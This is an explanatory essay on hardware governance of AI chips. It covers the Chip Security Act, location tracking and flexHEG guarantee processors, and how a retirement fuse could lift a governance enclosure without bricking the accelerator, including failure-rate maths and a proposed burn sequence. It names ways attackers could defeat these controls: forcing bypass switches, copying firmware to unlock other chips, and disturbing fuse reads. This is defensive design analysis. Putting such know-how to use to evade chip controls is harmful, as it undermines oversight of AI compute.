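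*The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, defends the bill before Congress on the grounds that it involves no kill switch. The group favours a location check that measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server, which locates the chip to within about 50 miles. A software update could add this check, which couldn't stop the chip or read its data. The group also claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring them. A manufacturer could still install one voluntarily or under another law.

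Those who want hardware that can stop a chip have tried to design around Nvidia's concerns. The open-source guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne prefer answers the charge of secrecy well, and with Petrie's embedded off-switch, an attacker gains little by defeating one circuit. These designs are less convincing about keys, because if all the circuits accept licences from the same authority, that authority can still stop every chip.

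A retirement fuse would address Nvidia's complaint that the control is permanent. But Nvidia's distinction between hardware and software doesn't determine whether a chip could still be controlled after retirement. Even if the H100 has no kill switch, as the company says, it could still have everything Petrie's licensing design needs to add one. An owner therefore needs to know what the manufacturer could install later, as well as what the chip contains today.

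The proposed Chip Security Act doesn't depend on new hardware either. The committee's version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers mechanisms enabled by software or firmware as well as hardware. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the bill's tracking measures. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the measures potentially infeasible.

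Later that month Nvidia extended its own tracking. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the company will require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that proves a chip's identity and location. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The Commerce Department uses its records in audits. The tool reports on chips and isn't described as able to stop them. But the obligation to use it comes from Nvidia's terms of business, so blowing a fuse could not end it. An owner who retired every control on a chip might still have to keep reporting its location to buy more chips.

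### Five controls and one fuse

A hypothetical accelerator has five controls and a retirement fuse inside its enclosure. The fuse connects only to a hardware gate, which permanently disconnects the guarantee processor when the fuse is blown. The network card and host computer are outside the enclosure.

| Control | Whose signature matters | Does the fuse retire it? | What else would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
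| Guarantee processor that blocks large training runs | The treaty's quorum | Yes | – |
| Licence check in the accelerator's own firmware | The manufacturer, which also chooses the regulator's key | No | Rule-free firmware and an end to the manufacturer's signing power |
| 10,000 licence-checking circuits across the chip | The regulator | No | A connection from the fuse to every circuit, or publication of the licence key |
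| Network card that needs approval for each connection | The network card's maker and the approving authority | No | A different card, and neighbours that accept the retired chip |
| Location-reporting software on the host computer | The software's supplier | No | Removing the software, if the law and the owner's contracts allow it |

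## Can the enclosure be retired without bricking the accelerator?

In that example the fuse only has to disconnect the guarantee processor, which is easy if the accelerator can work without it. That is probably true of the existing flexHEG prototype, which measures power use. Someone could unplug the prototype and the accelerator would keep running, but this also makes it little use for enforcing a rule. Designers make a governance mechanism hard to remove by making the accelerator depend on it, so that an attacker who cuts out the mechanism also loses the chip. Retirement has to remove the same mechanism and leave the chip working. The better the enclosure resists force, the more its designers have to prepare for retirement.

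Neither the flexHEG papers nor Petrie's proposal for an embedded off-switch includes a way to retire the hardware, so the requirements for retirement have to be inferred from how the designs work.

### A way around the interlock

In Petrie and Aarne's design, a flexHEG component called the interlock sits on the accelerator's main data path. Data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can check the work of an untrusted accelerator with little information about its internal design.

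If a retirement fuse only cut the power to the interlock, nothing could enter the accelerator, so it would be intact but unusable. One solution is to add a second set of wires that bypasses the interlock, with switches that set the route according to whether the fuse is blown.

How hard a bypass is to build depends on where the interlock is, which could be anywhere from the accelerator's memory to a separate switch on the network. An Nvidia H100 can exchange about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connection, and 128 over PCIe, the slower connection that leads to the wider network. The bypass has to carry all the data the interlock carried, so one beside the memory would need more than 20 times the capacity of one on the PCIe link. The bypass's switches would also be an obvious target for an attacker, since forcing them to the bypass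 position would stop every rule from being enforced.

Another solution is to leave the interlock in place and remove the guarantee processor's ability to stop traffic. Petrie and Aarne would prefer the processor to have direct access to a buffer on the data path while other circuits handle most of the data movement. A fuse could cut the processor off from the buffer and leave those circuits running. This needs no extra high-speed wiring, but the accelerator would depend on part of the enclosure for the rest of its life. If that part ran firmware, whoever signed the firmware could block traffic again, so the forwarding circuits should run no firmware.

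A removable interlock avoids both problems. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising component for outside companies to modify, and a technician could replace a governed card with an ordinary one after retirement. At half an hour each, 100,000 replacements would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 30 people. That labor would cost little compared with the accelerators. But if the card is inside the enclosure, the technician has to open the housing, which would set off an armed tamper response.

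### Keys that only the enclosure holds

The interlock may also encrypt the links between accelerators with session keys that the guarantee processors generate and share. A retired accelerator would lack those keys, so it couldn't read what governed accelerators sent. If the fuse shut down every guarantee processor in a cluster, nothing would generate session keys, and the retired accelerators might not be able to read each other's data either.

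The owner could turn encryption off, but it protects valuable models from anyone tapping the cables, so it would be better for the owner's software to supply the session keys. The software couldn't keep using one fixed key, because the proposed encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the key with a number that must never repeat with the same key. Even one repeat could let an attacker work out the key. A chip that kept the same key and restarted its count whenever the power came on would soon repeat a number. The hardware would therefore need an input through which the owner could load fresh keys. This input would have to stay closed before retirement, or the owner could use it to connect accelerators without the guarantee processor detecting it.

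If the encryption circuits stopped working along with the enclosure, the accelerator could encrypt the data itself. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that this would take 3% of an H100's computing power for all NVLink traffic and 11% for all memory traffic. An owner could probably accept the 3% loss.

The enclosure may also hold something that the accelerator needs to start. For example, the enclosure wall could contain a physically unclonable function, perhaps based on the electrical properties of a conductive mesh. Measuring the mesh would produce a key, and damaging the wall would destroy that key. Designers could use the key to encrypt the accelerator's firmware or its finely tuned settings. A retired accelerator would then work only until somebody removed the enclosure. To prevent this, before the fuse shut it down, the guarantee processor would have to make a copy of the firmware or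 settings that the accelerator could read without the enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could use that copy to unlock all their devices. If the authority retired one batch of accelerators in 2032 but planned to govern the rest until 2035, an attacker could copy the firmware from the first batch and use it to unlock the others. Encrypting tuned settings that differ from chip to chip would avoid this problem, so it is the better choice if chips may retire at different times.

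### Disarming the tamper response

Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, so an attacker has no single point to disable. Retiring the enclosure would require disarming every sensor, because any left armed could still trigger the response and destroy the accelerator.

Burning the fuse could cause a false alarm. The sensors detect voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature, and the burn uses a raised voltage and may heat the fuse link to hundreds of degrees. The link is so small that a sensor some distance away might not detect the burn, but the designers would have to test this. It is safer to disarm the response before the burn.

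How to disarm the enclosure depends on how it destroys the chip. Capacitors can drain safely through a resistor once a switch has disconnected their charger. Disarming a destructive antifuse array means cutting its high-voltage supply, which is awkward if the retirement fuse is an antifuse on the same supply. Nanothermite can't be drained, so designers could only disconnect its igniter, leaving reactive material on the chip that a second-hand buyer would want to know about.

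The sensors' backup battery creates another hazard. A cautious designer might treat a failing battery as an attack, since otherwise an attacker could wait for it to run down. Five years after retirement, there may be nobody maintaining the battery. The disarmed state therefore has to be stored in a fuse, because battery-backed memory would lose it when the battery failed.

Inspectors would also need to know about the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators regularly send an "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate any that stop sending it, so the guarantee processor should send a signed notice of retirement before its signals end.

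### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch makes the accelerator far more dependent on its governance hardware. It uses up to 10,000 licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, each of which also does a small job that the accelerator can't do without. In the simplest example, a block sends a data packet left if the first bit of the packet's address is 0 and right if it is 1. Each operation uses up part of the block's licence, and the block stops directing packets when the licence runs out.

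Petrie would put the transistors that check licences right beside those that do the essential work, so that anyone editing one set risks damaging the other. This also prevents anyone from removing the blocks at retirement, so they must keep routing packets without a licence.

Each block would need its own fuse, since a release signal shared by all the blocks would be a single point of attack. Every block could check a signed retirement order with the circuit it already uses for licences, then burn its fuse. An attacker who disturbed one block would then free only that block. Someone who stole the key for retirement orders could still free them all, so that key would need at least as much protection as the licence key.

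One of Petrie's alternative block designs uses no cryptography and instead compares parts of a large secret stored in antifuses. Because such a block couldn't check a signature, its designers might have to reserve part of the secret for the authoriser to reveal only at retirement.

Separate fuses make the release much harder to complete. Suppose, for illustration, that one burn in 10,000 fails. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have one failure on average, and the chance that every burn worked would be

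(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, about 63,000 would have at least one block that still needed a licence. Petrie argues that a fault in any part of an AI chip makes its overall results wrong, which is why an attacker has to defeat so many blocks. By the same argument, one block that still needed a licence would make the owner's results wrong. With three fuses in each block and a majority vote, only about 30 accelerators would have such a block, but each chip would need 30,000 fuses.

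A block that fails to release still accepts licences, so the owner could keep the accelerator running with them while trying the burn again. But Petrie warns that chips would stop working permanently if somebody destroyed all the keys for signing licences. If a treaty body retired the fleet's enclosures and then destroyed its keys, it would brick every accelerator that had an unreleased block. The treaty body should keep signing licences until every owner has tested every chip, or publish the keys.

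### How often do burns fail?

Texas Instruments (2023) warns in the datasheet for its AM68 processors that burning an eFuse can fail if the operating conditions or the programming sequence are wrong, and that such a failure "may render the TI device inoperable". The company accepts no liability for any device whose eFuses a customer has burned, because it can no longer confirm that the device met its specification before the burn.

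This legal warning shows who might pay for failures, but it gives no failure rate, so it doesn't show that they are common. An accelerator owner would want the purchase contract to require the manufacturer to replace chips that die during an authorised retirement.

Published failure rates vary a great deal, partly because they measure different things. Hutchins, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A High Output Power 1V Charge Pump and Power Switch*, tested metal eFuses on Intel 4, an advanced manufacturing process. Their circuit supplies the 1.6 to 2.1 volts and tens of milliamps needed to burn these fuses, and is meant for use after a chip has reached the customer. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 bits failed to burn between −40°C and 125°C, even when the chip's own supply fell to 0.95 volts.

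TSMC's figure is much lower. In *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory in 5nm High-K Metal-Gate FinFET CMOS*, Chou, Li and colleagues report an intrinsic error rate below one bit in a billion for bits burned in the field, and ten years of data retention at 125°C. This is probably the most relevant published evidence for AI accelerators, because TSMC makes most of them and the leading ones use processes of this generation or later. But "intrinsic" error rates generally leave out manufacturing defects, so the rate across a real fleet could be higher.

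The antifuse FPGAs that Actel once sold, and Microchip now sells, seem much worse at first. Microchip's *Programming Antifuse Devices* (2022) explains that the company burns a sample from every batch and expects 97% of chips to program successfully for most models. The company can't screen out every chip that will fail, and its tables of acceptable losses allow 8% to 15% of a large batch to fail, depending on the model.

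Those percentages are for whole chips, each of which contains many antifuses. If each chip has 100,000 antifuses to burn and 97% of chips succeed, only about one antifuse in 3 million fails, assuming failures are random. The customer also burns them on dedicated equipment before mounting the chip on a board, and Microchip recommends testing that equipment before every session. An accelerator that has spent six years in a data centre would have to burn its fuse with whatever power supply it still had.

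*A Commercial Field-Programmable Dense eFUSE Array Memory with 99.999% Sense Yield* (2008) gives a rate for reading fuses, which is little help in estimating how many burns succeed.

### Three fuses and one power supply

An illustrative failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lies between the limits from Intel and TSMC. At that rate, if 100,000 accelerators each had one retirement fuse, about 10 retirements would fail.

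With three fuses and a majority vote, retirement fails only if at least two burns fail. If p is the chance that one burn fails, and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

3p² − 2p³

which is about 3 in 100 million when p is 1 in 10,000. Across the fleet, the expected number of failures falls from 10 to 0.003.

Ten failures might be tolerable anyway. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A data centre that can handle this could also handle ten accelerators whose enclosures needed a second attempt at retirement, as long as the failed burns left the accelerators governed and working.

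The size of the enclosure matters too. If one enclosure with one fuse surrounded each rack of 72 accelerators, the expected number of stranded accelerators would still be 10. But most fleets would have no failures, and about one in seven would have a whole rack stranded.

The figure of 0.003 depends heavily on the fuses failing independently, and they may well share a power supply. In Hutchins and colleagues' design, one charge pump can serve about 48,000 fuses. If the pump is too weak, all three retirement fuses may burn badly together. If one failure in ten has a shared cause like this, all three fuses fail together on 1 chip in 100,000, which means about one failed retirement across the fleet. That is more than 300 times the original figure, and adding fuses on the same supply would hardly reduce it.

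Checking the supply would help more. Hutchins and colleagues' circuit produces a "power good" signal once the pump reaches the chosen voltage, and firmware checks for this signal before burning anything. The circuit also continually adjusts the pump's output, because without feedback a lightly loaded pump could produce about 3 volts, enough to overstress the circuits. A retirement circuit could use the same checks, burn one fuse at a time to limit the load, and have a second pump in case the first has failed.

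Conversely, an unburned fuse may read as burned, which would retire an accelerator that should still be governed. Synopsys allows for both kinds of error in one of its antifuse memories. If the customer uses the extra error-correction bits, the memory can repair a bit that failed to burn, a "leaky" bit, or a random error in each word. It can also store each bit in two cells.

The voting rule determines which error is more likely. The table assumes 100,000 accelerators, independent errors, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of each kind of error per fuse. For false retirement, that is the chance over the whole period of governance.

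| Fuses that must read as burned | Expected failed retirements | Expected false retirements |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10 | 10 |
| Any one of three | 0.0000001 | 30 |
| Any two of three | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| All three | 30 | 0.0000001 |

A majority vote is the best compromise if both errors matter equally. A shared fault would also invalidate this calculation, for example if the circuit that reads all three fuses drifted until it read unburned fuses as burned. The figures cover only accidental errors, and someone who deliberately disturbs the reading, as Cullen did on the RP2350, may change all three values at once.

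### A possible burn sequence

No published procedure covers retiring a governance enclosure. The sequence in this table is original but based on existing chips, and nobody has built or tested it. It assumes three retirement fuses with a majority vote, and a tamper circuit that can read them directly.

| Step | What happens | State after a power cut during this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorise | The retirement circuit checks the signed order and sets an "in progress" flag | Governed; the owner may need to submit the order again |
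| 2. Stop work | The owner saves the current job and the accelerator leaves its cluster | Governed; the job can restart from its last saved copy |
| 3. Hand over keys | The guarantee processor copies what the accelerator needs to run alone, and the chip checks the copy | Governed; the originals remain and the chip repeats the copying |
| 4. Disarm | The tamper circuit suspends its destructive response for a few minutes | Governed; the response rearms when the time runs out |
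| 5. Burn | The chip checks its voltage, then burns the fuses one at a time | Governed if fewer than two fuses read as burned, otherwise retired; the chip finishes the remaining burns |
| 6. Read back | The chip measures each fuse against a stricter limit than usual and uses a spare if one is weak | Retired if at least two fuses read as burned, otherwise governed; the chip repeats the measurements |
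| 7. Reset | The chip restarts with the new values, opens the bypass, and leaves the tamper response permanently disarmed | Retired; the chip restarts again |
| 8. Test | The owner runs a known computation, checks the links and clears the flag | Retired; the owner repeats the test |

The flag in step 1 follows a method in Microchip's *Zeroization Flow*, which describes how a chip thoroughly erases its flash memory. The chip sets a flag before it begins erasing, checks the flag every time it starts up, and clears it only after verifying the erasure. If the power fails, the chip resumes the erasure where it left off or starts it over. Microchip's procedure burns no fuses, but a retirement circuit could track its progress in the same way. The flag must not lift any rules by itself, or an attacker could lift them just by setting it.

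The copy made in step 3 should stay locked until the chip detects that it has been retired. Otherwise an owner could interrupt the sequence and keep both the secrets and a governed accelerator. The disarming in step 4 is temporary because, if it were permanent, an owner with a valid order could cut the power just before the burn and keep an accelerator that still looked governed to inspectors but no longer resisted tampering.

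In OpenTitan's fuse controller, new values take effect only after a restart. A retirement circuit with the same design could read the fuses back before restarting, while the enclosure was still working, and try to correct any weak ones.

The retirement circuit might not be able to retry a failed burn on the same fuse. CHIPS Alliance states that Caliptra's fuse controller checks whether a memory word is blank before writing to it, and returns an error if it isn't. A retirement circuit with the same restriction would need each fuse in a separate word, with spare words for second attempts. Caliptra also has an area for trial burns in the factory, where uncorrectable errors don't raise an alarm. A similar area on an accelerator would allow a trial burn just before step 5, which would test the ageing voltage supply without risking the real fuses.

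Other protections could flag a legitimate burn as an attack and interrupt the sequence. OpenTitan avoids this by suspending its regular comparison of registers and fuses while it changes the life-cycle state, because the two can disagree until the chip restarts. According to OpenTitan, the memory also needs a stable clock to burn fuses reliably, so the accelerator's clock should be running at a fixed speed before step 5.

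An accidental power cut during the burn is very unlikely. Three burns at 200 microseconds each, as in IBM's 2002 design, take 0.6 milliseconds. If an accelerator lost power unexpectedly ten times a year, the chance of a cut during that time would be about 1 in 5 billion. The more realistic dangers are a weak power supply, a reset caused by the burn, or someone deliberately cutting the power. It would still be sensible to retire and test one rack before the rest of the fleet, since a design mistake would affect every chip in the same way.

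### When a half-written value means a dead chip

This sequence would not work with a life-cycle memory like OpenTitan's, where an unrecognised pattern shuts the chip down. All 20 words of that memory change when an OpenTitan chip moves from normal use to the state for returned parts, so a power cut partway through would leave the chip unusable.

Caliptra has the same rule, which is reasonable for a security chip because the manufacturer would rather lose the chip than expose its secrets. Retirement also means something different for Caliptra. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the final production state and the state for returned parts mark the end of a chip's working life, and scrapping the chip erases the secrets in its fuses.

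Some chips respond less drastically to damaged fuse values. Microchip's *Device Fuse Integrity Check* describes start-up code that tries a second set of boot settings if the preferred set fails its check. If both fail, the chip stops in a known safe state called interactive mode. The equivalent for an accelerator would be to remain governed and request the retirement order again.

A majority vote of three fuses avoids the problem because every combination has a meaning. The accelerator is governed if none or one is burned, and retired if two or three are. But this gives up the protection OpenTitan gets from its secret patterns, since anyone who can burn two fuses can retire the accelerator.

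No way of reading the fuses can prevent both unauthorized retirements and the reversal of genuine ones. If extra burns can never undo a retirement, a memory with every bit burned must count as retired, so anyone able to burn every bit can retire the chip. If the chip instead accepts only one exact pattern, someone could cancel a genuine retirement by burning a few more bits. Locking the memory after step 8 would prevent that, but the lock is another burn that can fail.

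The majority vote seems the better choice for an accelerator. A secret pattern protects the treaty partners only until somebody extracts it from one chip, while extra burns remain a danger to the owner for as long as the memory is writable. With a vote, the treaty partners depend on the circuit that controls the burning current, so that circuit needs the strongest protection in the enclosure.
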